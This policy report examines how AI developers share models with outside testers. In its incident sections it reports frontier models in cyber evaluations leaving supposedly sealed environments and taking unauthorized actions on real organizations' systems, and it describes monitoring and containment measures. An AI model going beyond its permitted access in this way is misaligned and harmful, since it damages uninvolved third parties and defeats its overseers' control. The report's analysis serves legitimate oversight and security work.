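| Arrangement | What the developer must trust | What the tester must trust | Access level | Used at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model goes to a trusted tester | The tester's promises and computer security | Its own security, and its ability to stop submitted software from leaking the test | Black-box in NIST's face tests, deeper if the developer supplies the weights openly | Yes for face recognition, barely begun for general AI models |
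| Tester queries the developer's model | The tester not to copy the model through its answers | The developer not to keep the questions or swap the model | Usually black-box, deeper if the developer allows it | Yes |
| Both use an enclave | The chip manufacturer, the host and the approved code | The same, plus any code it cannot inspect | Black-box in the Gemini tests, deeper in principle | No, only pilots |

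An open consortium could use different arrangements for different material. NIST could hold models whose developers are willing to share a copy, including open-weight models, and run them on its own sequestered tests. For a closed model, queries are the simplest choice if the tester can replace its questions afterward. An enclave is worth the extra work when leaks of the weights and of the questions would both be very damaging.

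Tallgrass, the hypothetical Ohio company with a Korean parent, would then not need a copy of the developer's weights. NIST could use an enclave to run its own questions on the closed model without showing them to Tallgrass or the developer.

A developer that can read a tester's queries can notice when they look more like an attempt at distillation than a safety test. It cannot do this when the queries are hidden inside an enclave, so the two sides would have to either agree before the run on a limit to the number of answers or let only scores leave the enclave.

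Releasing only scores would also keep dangerous details from spreading, but it would make some tests much less useful. AVERI's staff judged Gemini's responses themselves, and researchers usually have to read a model's responses to learn why it failed. Once those responses leave the enclave, its encryption no longer protects them.

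## Incidents in which shared access failed

In the publicly known cases, shared access to an AI model failed because someone reposted a file, left a folder open or connected a test machine to the internet by mistake. None required breaking a processor's security. Most involved customers, contractors or hired testers rather than members of a government consortium, but they still show what tends to go wrong when a developer gives outsiders access to its model or information about it.

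### Meta's LLaMA weights

In February 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. People at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access. Meta approved applicants case by case, and its license allowed only noncommercial research.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through a file-sharing network. The poster may have been an approved researcher or someone who had obtained the files from one. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not remove those already on private computers. It said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it kept the process for the time being. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

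Meta later counted more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. Checking that an applicant works at a university does not reveal what they will do with the model, and it took only one person to leak it. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy might have deterred the leaker or helped Meta find the source, though it would not have reversed the leak. NIST's consortium has far fewer members, but a model that one of them downloaded and leaked would spread just as fast.

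### Contractors' open documents

Surge AI hires people to write and rate answers for training AI models. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Surge had left material about its work for Anthropic in a Google Drive folder that anyone could open. The material listed websites that workers could use as sources and websites they had to avoid. It went offline after the reporters asked about it. Surge said that it restricted documents by project and access level where possible, and that it was looking into the matter.

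The lists probably embarrassed the two companies more than they helped a competitor. But Anthropic said it had not known about the document, and a developer can hardly ask a supplier to protect a file it does not know exists. Evaluators produce many such files, including notes on failed prompts and spreadsheets of a model's mistakes, and some would be much more useful to an attacker than a list of newspapers.

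A month earlier, Business Insider had found a similar problem at Scale AI, which later developed the DualChem test with the US government. Scale kept instructions for its Google, Meta and xAI projects in documents that anyone with the link could read. It responded by disabling public sharing from the systems it managed, which is a better fix than reminding staff to be careful because it still works when somebody forgets.

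### Alleged copying by Chinese companies

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. OpenAI sold access to those models under terms that forbade using the answers to build a competitor. During the peer review of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web text used to train R1's base model would have included some AI-written material. By 2025 the web contained a great deal of text written by OpenAI's models, so traces of it in another model would not prove deliberate copying.

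Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic based the accusations on its own logs, which outsiders have not been able to examine, and it competes with all three. Its numbers are therefore one side's account, although Anthropic was in a good position to count its own traffic.

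Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, its terms prohibit distillation, and it monitors its traffic. If Anthropic is right, the copiers used false identities to get around the regional ban and spread their queries across many accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest evaluator could exceed in an afternoon.

Afterward, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it said were the routes that fake customers used most often. A research consortium is a similar route, though a company could not easily obtain 24,000 memberships in one. A member could still pass a smaller set of the model's answers to a company outside the consortium.

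### A reported breach through a vendor

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, to a small group of organizations that included Apple and Goldman Sachs. Within days, reports emerged that a handful of outsiders had been using the model since its launch through a system linked to a contractor (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

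Anthropic had restricted the model to chosen partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access, apparently through a vendor's environment. It did not confirm that the access had happened or announce a fix. If the report was accurate, choosing partners carefully would not have prevented it.

### One testing vendor and three developers

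Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased models for several frontier developers. It checks whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by having it attack a simulated company network, often with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model under test at Irregular had acted on real systems belonging to outsiders.

The main control was isolation. Anthropic and OpenAI both say the prompts told their models they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, while OpenAI (2026) and Meta call it a misconfiguration. One scenario also used an invented company name that matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks such names but missed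 this one.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that anyone breached customers' systems or leaked their data. The developers kept their models, but the incidents harmed outside organizations that had signed no agreement with anyone involved in the tests. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organization's real data.

Anthropic discovered the problem after an incident at OpenAI prompted it to search its own records. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a sealed environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Irregular was not involved in that incident.

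| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| July 24 | It has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | It tells Irregular and begins contacting the three affected organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its own |
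| August 5 | Meta confirms that one of its models was involved |

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months earlier. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The warning then got from Irregular to OpenAI in two days, so a shared supplier can spread a warning quickly, but only after someone has found the fault.

The first review, which covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, also missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic did not discover it until August, through a later search of about 481 million transcripts, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same partner had built the test in that incident too.

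### Counting the failures

The three companies shared a vendor, Irregular, which explains the timing of their disclosures better than a publicity stunt does. Once Irregular knew what to look for in one customer's tests, it could look for the same thing in the others'. One security specialist quoted by Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, suspected a stunt because several companies had conveniently found the same problem at once. Press coverage made the disclosures look like separate breaches, and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called Meta's the third in recent weeks.

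Irregular says that all the later disclosures concerned the issue Anthropic had already made public, and it traces that issue to a single test scenario. This explanation fits OpenAI's incident, which involved the same kind of mistaken company name, but it does not account for all three incidents Anthropic describes, which occurred in three different scenarios. The wider fault was that tests meant to run without internet access had it, and replacing one company name would not have fixed that.

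Irregular says these failures occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after a model had taken hundreds of steps. The company commonly runs thousands of simulations for a customer within two or three days, so nobody can read every transcript as it appears. Ordinary security software also does little to detect the failures, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to look like an attack.

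A consortium that sent every model to one trusted tester would run the same risk, because one badly configured machine could affect every developer. If members tested models with safeguards off in the shared environments that NIST originally planned, NIST would be in much the same position as Irregular.

Using several suppliers would spread the risk but not necessarily reduce it. Having a second organization check the first one's setup would do more to prevent the mistake. Few companies do this work, so there may not be many candidates. Irregular has also carried out research with the UK AI Security Institute, which had its own incident that July.

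### The UK institute's July incident

Developers trust the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) enough to let it switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. On July 25, 2026, AISI began an evaluation in which seven models, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to break into simulated networks.

Virtual machines successfully kept the models out of the institute's other systems. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt named the networks the models could attack but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible by the intended route.

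AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorized actions that models took affecting real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it says harm was sometimes narrowly avoided thanks to an alert member of the public.

That is about one run in 12, a far higher rate than Irregular's. The institute's models had internet access by design and faced an unusually hard task, so the higher rate doesn't show that the institute was more careless. The comparison suggests that a test's setup can matter more than the tester's reputation.

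Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on July 28, three days after the evaluation began. Within about an hour, they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. General network monitoring raised the alarm, since nobody had set up a system to watch this evaluation as it ran. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

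Earlier that month, AISI had described using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. In April it had reported that a model inside one of its test environments had identified the organization running the test and a member of staff. The institute's engineers already knew that models could learn more from an environment than intended. But they had accepted open internet access for earlier, weaker models and, by the institute's own account, did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

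An OpenAI model used something that another company's model had left in public during the same evaluation, even though the two developers had no contact with each other through the test. A consortium that tests rivals' models side by side would therefore have to separate the runs from one another as well as from the outside world.

### What each organization changed

| Organization | First steps | Further changes | Status |
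|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Disabled the faulty scenario, reviewed its logs, notified those affected | Checks on names before each run, agreed descriptions of each test's setup, more human review | Audit continuing and guidance planned when it published its account |
| Anthropic | Paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Required practices for outside testers | Outside tests resumed by August 31 |
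| OpenAI | Disclosed the two incidents at outside testers | A review of how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards | Announced August 4 |
| Meta | Opened an investigation | A full account once it had the facts | Promised in August |
| AISI | Stopped the runs, isolated the machines | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, redesigned tests | Most evaluations resumed around October 1 |

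OpenAI's planned review also covers credentials, the conditions for stopping a test, and who must notify whom when something goes wrong. After the separate Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

Anthropic's changes are the most useful to a consortium because they tell outside testers what to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

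- The test runs in a sealed environment that can reach only the model's own interface, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The access keys for the model stay outside that environment.
- Before the real test, the tester has the model look for ways out, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because models given an impossible one tend to look for other routes.
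- The prompt states what is off limits as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" remains a rule even if a connection turns out to exist, whereas "You do not have internet access" simply becomes false.
- A monitor watches the run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester have to work out together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the limits of the test. NIST could write most of these practices into a project's research plan. Anthropic limits them to cyber evaluations, and they would be excessive for a test of arithmetic.

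Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April 2026, temporarily reassigning about 150 product engineers, but says the effort missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Outside testing is easy to overlook because it runs on someone else's machines and involves no customers.

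Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests also gave no warning that its models might behave this badly. It has since added a test with a deliberately faulty setup and no permitted solution. This may catch similar behavior, but a tester would be unwise to leave a connection open just because a model had passed it.

The UK institute had promised three changes before it resumed its riskiest work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has made them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute now has to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months after the incident. It calls the changes the first phase of the work, and it is too early to judge whether they have prevented anything.

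### Which causes vetting could have caught

| Case | Cause | Could vetting have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | A hostile or careless recipient | Possibly, with much closer checks on each person |
| Surge AI's folder | A careless supplier | Not by checking its owners, though a security assessment might have |
| Alleged distillation | Hostile customers, if the accusations are right | Partly, by exposing false identities |
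| Mythos Preview | A compromised supplier, if the report is right | Not by checking the approved partners, though an assessment of the vendor might have |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A faulty test environment at the developer | No |
| Irregular | A faulty test environment at a shared supplier | No |
| AISI | A faulty test environment at a government body | No |

Vetting here means checking an organization's identity, owners and employees. It would have been most useful against the alleged distillation, because a developer that verified every customer could have refused at least some of the false accounts. It might have stopped the LLaMA leak, but only if the person responsible had shown some warning sign beforehand, and a graduate student with a clean record may not show any.

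NIST's screening would have done nothing about the three faulty environments. Irregular worked for some of the most security-conscious AI companies, and the UK institute is part of a government, so both would presumably pass it easily. Inspecting their test machines would have been more useful than checking their staff or owners again.

No case in the table resulted from a concealed foreign owner. The concern still has some basis because, as RAND warned, most operations by well-resourced states never become public. The national laboratories have longer experience with that kind of espionage. The accidents are easier to see, partly because the organizations responsible chose to report them.

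### Incidents nobody has reported

Seven cases are too few to estimate how often shared access fails, and they are not a random sample. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute disclosed their own failures, and journalists uncovered the contractors' folders. An organization that never searched its transcripts would have found nothing to disclose. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company had already looked for similar ones.

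The organization that made the mistake often also investigates it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute all planned to involve METR, an independent AI evaluator, in reviews of their incidents, and OpenAI also planned to include Redwood Research. Such a review could check whether a company's description matches its transcripts, but it would not reveal incidents at organizations that had not asked for one.

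No public register requires developers and evaluators to report failures of shared access. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Irregular tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-written summary that does not represent the OECD's official views. The monitor can help people find incidents that are already public, but it cannot count those that companies keep private.

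No incident in the NIST AI Consortium itself appears to be publicly known. This is only slightly reassuring, because the restarted consortium has had little time for anything to go wrong, and the access provisions in its 2023 agreement do not require members to report a breach. If one member had exposed another's draft results, the public would probably not have heard about it.

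## National laboratories and classified testing

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, three of which look after the country's nuclear weapons. The laboratories have worked with foreign scientists for decades, which has required letting them into some research while keeping them out of the rest. Their rules are much more detailed than those of NIST's consortium, and auditors have repeatedly checked whether staff follow them.

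### How a laboratory admits a foreign researcher

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated March 31, sets the rules for unclassified work. It covers almost anyone without US citizenship, including green-card holders, and applies to remote access as well as visits. An engineer in Seoul would therefore need approval to log in to a laboratory's computers.

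How thoroughly the department checks a foreigner depends partly on their country. The department keeps a list of sensitive countries in three groups: state sponsors of terrorism, "countries of risk" such as China and Russia, and a less sensitive group of "other designated countries". A foreigner counts as coming from a listed country if they were born there, hold its citizenship, or work for an organization based there. A Canadian born in Shanghai therefore gets the same checks as a Chinese citizen.

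The subject also matters. Sensitive subjects include export-controlled technology, information about weaknesses in computer systems, and areas the department restricts under its science and technology risk matrix. A draft evaluation describing an unfixed flaw in an AI model might well fall into the second group. The matrix covers emerging technologies that need protection but that other controls do not reach. Jay Tilden, who directs the department's intelligence and counterintelligence office, names AI as one of the matrix's areas in *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (2025).

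| Request | Check of government records | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|
| An Italian, ordinary subject, ordinary area | None required | Four years |
| An Italian, sensitive subject | Before access, or afterward at a site with no classified work | Two years |
| Someone from an "other designated country" | Before access, though users of some research facilities may start first | Two years |
| Someone from a country of risk, ordinary subject | Before access | Two years |
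| Someone from a country of risk, restricted technology | Before access, with extra counterintelligence vetting and usually an under secretary's approval | Two years |

The laboratory first records what the person wants to see, where, why, and which of the department's programs would benefit. Most foreign researchers submit a résumé that covers every job since they were 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. They also sign a statement warning that false information can lead to prosecution. People from the two groups of countries subject to stricter rules fill in a longer questionnaire.

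The counterintelligence office then asks other government agencies whether they have any information about the person. The department calls this an indices check. It can only find what some agency already knows, so a young researcher whom no agency has noticed will pass. A check is valid for two years, after which the office has to repeat it.

Tilden told Congress in December 2025 that all foreign nationals go through indices checks. The order that followed three months later does not require that, as the first row of the table shows.

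Each laboratory also has a site security plan. Under the plan, staff check whether the work involves export-controlled technology and whether it needs a license. The plan also lists the people who may approve access, all of whom must be US citizens, and sets out when visitors need an escort.

Every foreign researcher has a host, a laboratory employee who understands the work well enough to know what the visitor is doing and is responsible for the visitor's conduct. The laboratory must limit each host to a reasonable number of visitors. The nine provisions of the NIST consortium's 2023 template create no such role, so nobody at NIST would have the specific job of noticing if a member's engineer started asking for files unrelated to the project.

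Access can also change after approval. Researchers must report a new job within 30 days. If the laboratory learns something important about a researcher, it has 30 days to decide whether to suspend, revoke or continue access. Staff must close the record within 15 days of the last day of access, which should help catch the forgotten accounts that worried Hurel and colleagues.

Berkeley Lab, an unclassified laboratory in California, tells its staff to allow 60 days for anyone from a sensitive country and offers no way to speed up the review. Paperwork for visitors from other countries takes about 21 days, but they can come before the department finishes its review. Approval at Berkeley does not carry over to another laboratory, and a returning visitor needs a new request.

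The order lets laboratories share information on ordinary subjects without a review if it is already public, or if they have documented that they will publish it and share it widely with other scientists. Much of the consortium's work, such as templates for describing datasets, would qualify.

A second exemption is harder to justify for AI. Scientists from countries of risk who use certain research facilities at the non-weapons laboratories do not need the extra review for restricted technology. Those facilities include some of the department's supercomputers. The scientists still go through the ordinary records check.

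Suppose Tallgrass, the fictional Ohio company with a Korean parent, wanted its five-person team to work on a model at Berkeley. The department put South Korea in the milder group of sensitive countries in 2025. If South Korea is still in that group, the Korean engineer would have to wait for her review. Her four colleagues, if they are US citizens, would need no review under the order, even though a Korean company owns their employer.

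The consortium's paperwork covers owners but apparently not nationality, which is almost the opposite gap. A consortium would have to ask about both to find both kinds of foreign link.

### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Congress added a much blunter rule in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Section 3112 bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that support the reactors in Navy ships. Areas open to the public are exempt.

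The energy secretary can waive the ban for one person at a time but must certify to Congress that admitting the person serves national security. The administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, can do the same at sites the NNSA runs. Someone with a waiver still goes through the ordinary checks.

The ban covers citizens of the four countries and anyone acting for their governments, regardless of birthplace. A Canadian born in Shanghai could still enter Los Alamos after the ordinary checks. Tilden testified that the department had imposed the ban quickly and granted waivers only as the law allows, but his written statement does not give the number of waivers.

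The other 14 laboratories can still admit citizens of all four countries. Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee quoted the department's fiscal 2025 figures for Chinese nationals in a June letter, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026).

| Kind of access | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Short visits | 1,900 |
| Long research assignments | 1,300 |
| Jobs | 2,100 |
| Uses of research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 |

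These figures can't be added up to count people, because one scientist may visit twice and use a facility ten times. The senators described the numbers as a systemic exposure. The figures show that the exposure is large, but not how many of these people worked on anything sensitive or whether any of them took anything.

Lawmakers have since proposed closing all 17 laboratories to citizens of the four countries and Cuba, according to *СМИ* (2026), the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's summary of an American press report. Tilden argued in 2025 for risk-based strategies instead of blanket bans, because the laboratories need foreign talent to compete in AI.

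### OpenAI's model on a classified machine

Los Alamos has one of the few publicly known copies of a closed frontier model that neither the developer nor its cloud partners control. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. By August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Scientists from all three weapons laboratories share it.

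A model can't run on a computer without its weights, so OpenAI must have allowed a copy onto Venado. OpenAI can log every question and close an account on its own service, but it presumably gave up some of that control on Venado, because a classified network is cut off from the public internet. The terms for copying, inspecting and eventually deleting the weights do not appear to be public.

In return, OpenAI got protections that few consortium members could match. Users of a classified network need security clearances, and the machine is in a guarded laboratory. An insider could still take the weights, but the laboratories already have to protect nuclear weapon designs from the same people who would want to steal a model.

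The laboratories use o3 mainly for research, not evaluation. Their access shows that a developer will sometimes hand over a closed model when the recipients are few and very well guarded, but it gives little reason to expect a developer to do the same for 190 consortium members.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission could give many more outsiders access to the laboratories' computers. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to build AI models for science using the Department of Energy's data and supercomputers. Companies and universities can take part through cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), facility-use agreements and similar arrangements. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

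The executive order told the energy secretary to write standard agreements for sharing data and models. It also called for uniform cybersecurity standards for collaborators from outside the government and procedures to vet and authorize them. These collaborators must comply with the rules on classified information, privacy and exports.

This goes well beyond the NIST consortium's 2023 template, which sets no technical standard for the computers that hold a contributed model. If the department wrote a good standard for outside collaborators, NIST could use it too. For now, the order is evidence of what the government wants the rules to achieve, and no public audit has examined how they work.

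### Testing for nuclear risks without sharing secrets

An AI company that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon may not know which questions are dangerous, because the answers are classified. The government knows, but it can't tell the company which ones without revealing classified information.

Anthropic and NNSA found a way around this. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into these two kinds.

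Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts so that it did not have to show the government its users' conversations. NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the classifier was 96% accurate, so it got about a dozen prompts wrong. FedScoop notes that the classifier could flag innocent conversations. Anthropic has since deployed it on Claude's traffic and reports that it works well there, though outsiders can't check that against real conversations.

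The consortium's chemical and biological group could try something similar. A laboratory with secret knowledge of a pathogen could give developers a list of warning signs, then grade their classifiers on invented examples. This would not require giving developers the secret or giving the laboratory the developers' weights or user data.

The list of signs would still need some protection. Someone who had it could word a request to avoid each sign, and every graded example reveals a little more about what the government considers dangerous. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Other developers could copy the method without receiving the list, then ask NNSA for lists of their own.

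### The Commerce Department's agreements with developers

By May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing center (then called CAISI, now CAISSI) had agreements with five developers and had finished more than 40 evaluations. Some were on unreleased models, and many were done with safeguards reduced. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

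An unreleased model with reduced safeguards is about the worst thing a tester could lose. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements let the center test in classified settings. These settings protect both the model and the test questions, because a good question about a weapon can reveal what its author knows.

A classified network might also have prevented an accident like the one at the UK institute in July. Without an internet connection, the models could not have reached outside systems, though they could still have caused trouble inside the network.

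Other government agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The center set it up in November 2024 with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the national laboratories were involved from the start.

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department, which officials signed in July and August 2024, divides the testing between them.

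| Subject | Energy Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Leads classified and unclassified tests | Staff may learn classified conclusions if they have clearance and need to know |
| Chemical and biological threats | Runs classified and unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests |
| Cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control | No lead role | Leads unclassified tests |
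| Access to companies' models | Uses what Commerce arranges | Negotiates for both departments |

The need-to-know rule is a simple form of compartmentalization. Even with a clearance, a Commerce official can't read the results of a nuclear test unless their work requires it. By contrast, every member of the NIST consortium gets 30 days to review draft results.

The memorandum also requires a separate agreement for laboratory staff to take part in the consortium, so a laboratory does not automatically join the consortium's banks and universities when one of its scientists tests a closed model for the center. If the two departments need to exchange a company's proprietary information, their lawyers negotiate any agreement needed to protect it.

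The memorandum isn't legally binding. It runs until August 2029 unless the departments end it earlier, and either can leave with 30 days' notice. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported in May 2026 that companies could also withdraw from their agreements at any time and that the center could not block a release.

Developers can refuse to send models to the center. This weakens oversight, as critics say, but it probably helps the security of the models a little. The center has a strong reason to be careful, because a developer that distrusts its security can withhold the next model. No theft of a model from these tests appears to be publicly known, but that is weak evidence that the models are secure, because the center publishes so little about the tests.

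### Audits of foreign visits

Auditors have criticized the laboratories' handling of foreign visitors since at least the 1990s. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) called for tighter controls, and GAO's testimony *Department of Energy* (1998) reported that the problems persisted. The Department of Energy's inspector general found more faults in 2002 and 2008.

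The most detailed public check is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Department of Energy's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2019). About 55,000 foreign nationals took part in visits and assignments in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, roughly 20,000 from sensitive countries or state sponsors of terrorism. The auditors examined 534 visits and assignments at three laboratories and a headquarters office.

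| Problem | Visits affected |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing information in the tracking database | 398 of 534 (75%) |
| Records check missing, late or expired | 36 of the 268 that needed one (13%) |
| Approval missing or doubtful | 79 of 534 (15%) |
| No individual security plan, at a site that required one | 34 |
| Immigration status apparently expired during the visit | 2 of 534 |

The 75% is less alarming than it sounds, because much of it was poor record-keeping. One site had faults in 136 of its 137 records, and in 134 of them staff had not entered the name of the person who approved the visit. A wrong passport date is a minor error, though it could matter if the FBI, which receives the data, were trying to identify someone.

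The missing checks are more serious. Staff never ran 11 of them and finished 23 only after approving the visit, and two others expired before the visitor left. One site accounted for 35 of these 36 cases and also approved 26 visits with signatures that nobody could match to a name. An average across all four sites would hide how badly that site was doing.

Site officials blamed unclear instructions and a lack of training. The department accepted the recommendations, and one office explained that the database had marked only some fields as required. The office in charge of the database declined to require training and offered to remind users about the manual instead. The 2026 order is more specific than the one the auditors examined, but no later public audit seems to have repeated the 2019 test.

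The auditors saw no sign of unauthorized access in the 534 visits they checked, but this is only partly reassuring. Even with a random sample and perfect detection, they would have had about a 5% chance of finding no cases if one visit in 180 involved unauthorized access. That rate would mean around 300 cases among 55,000 visits. The auditors could not recognize every case, so the true number could be higher, though it could also be zero.

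### Audits of outside ties and funding

Employees can also give information away through outside work. The department bans its staff and laboratory employees from foreign governments' talent recruitment programs and requires them to disclose certain other ties to countries of risk. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) reviewed all 89 disclosures that 16 of the laboratories reported in fiscal 2021 and 2022 and found that 49 (55%) lacked required information.

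Laboratories also failed to submit nine quarterly reports. A departmental body that was supposed to review the reports had never done so. The department responded by removing that body from the rules, leaving program offices to review them.

The department accepted all five recommendations but objected to the inspector general's warning that national security might not be protected. It called that conclusion "overly broad" because the inspectors had looked only at reporting and administration. It also said that counterintelligence staff had received the relevant information in other ways.

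Both sides have a point. A disclosure can omit a required detail and still alert the right person, but a reviewer can't do much with a report that never arrives. The inspectors did not test how often counterintelligence staff had missed something, so their work can't settle the disagreement.

The latest audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026), is more favorable. It examined the office that screens grants, loans and other awards for foreign influence. The office had grown from three people in May 2023 to 17 in August 2025, and the auditors judged that it had enough staff and authority.

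But it had worked for more than two years without a finished handbook. It met counterintelligence officials weekly but had no written agreement about who did what, and it hadn't formally set training requirements. The department agreed to fix these problems. NIST's screeners may face similar difficulties as they admit new consortium members twice a year, but outsiders can't see their procedures.

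The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) looked into a claim that the weapons laboratories had broken export rules by publishing research, and did not substantiate it.

### Papers written with Chinese institutions

Congressional investigators counted published papers instead of checking forms. *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, identified about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that had both Energy Department funding or support and Chinese research ties. The papers involved more than 730 of the department's awards and contracts.

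Roughly half of the papers, about 2,200, involved partners in China's defense research and industrial base. In one case, researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee co-wrote a paper on electronic conductivity with a state-owned Chinese electronics group. The Pentagon had listed the group as a Chinese military company two years before the paper came out.

The department did not immediately answer questions about the report, according to AP's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says*. Tilden defended the department's controls in testimony the next day. He described them in general terms and acknowledged that awareness of research security was uneven, particularly at universities.

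Counting joint papers can reveal collaborations that an audit of paperwork would pass because they followed every procedure. But the count is a poor measure of theft, because the papers are public and the Chinese military could have read them without helping to write them. The greater risk is that colleagues share failed experiments, unpublished data and practical tricks while working together, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

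The total also includes papers by university scientists with Energy Department grants who may never have entered a national laboratory, and it would count a paper on ocean chemistry the same as one on radar. The committee's figures are good evidence that the department paid for many collaborations that Congress considers unwise, but weak evidence of how much China gained from them.

### Losses that audits miss

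Audits of this kind mostly measure whether people followed procedures, which matters because a check can't stop anyone if nobody runs it. But even a perfect score would not show that the laboratories had lost nothing, since the most damaging losses may not appear in the paperwork.

A laboratory employee answered "no" from 2019 through 2021 when asked about ties to foreign governments. The inspector general's investigators later concluded that the answers were false. Someone checking only whether the employee had completed the forms would have found nothing wrong.

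People also keep what they learned after their access ends, even if it ends on time. NBC News' *America's nuclear secrets are vulnerable to fraudsters and spies, watchdog report says* describes an earlier finding that China had recruited at least 154 Chinese scientists who had worked on government-sponsored research at Los Alamos over two decades. Many of them may have had valid approvals and broken no rules there.

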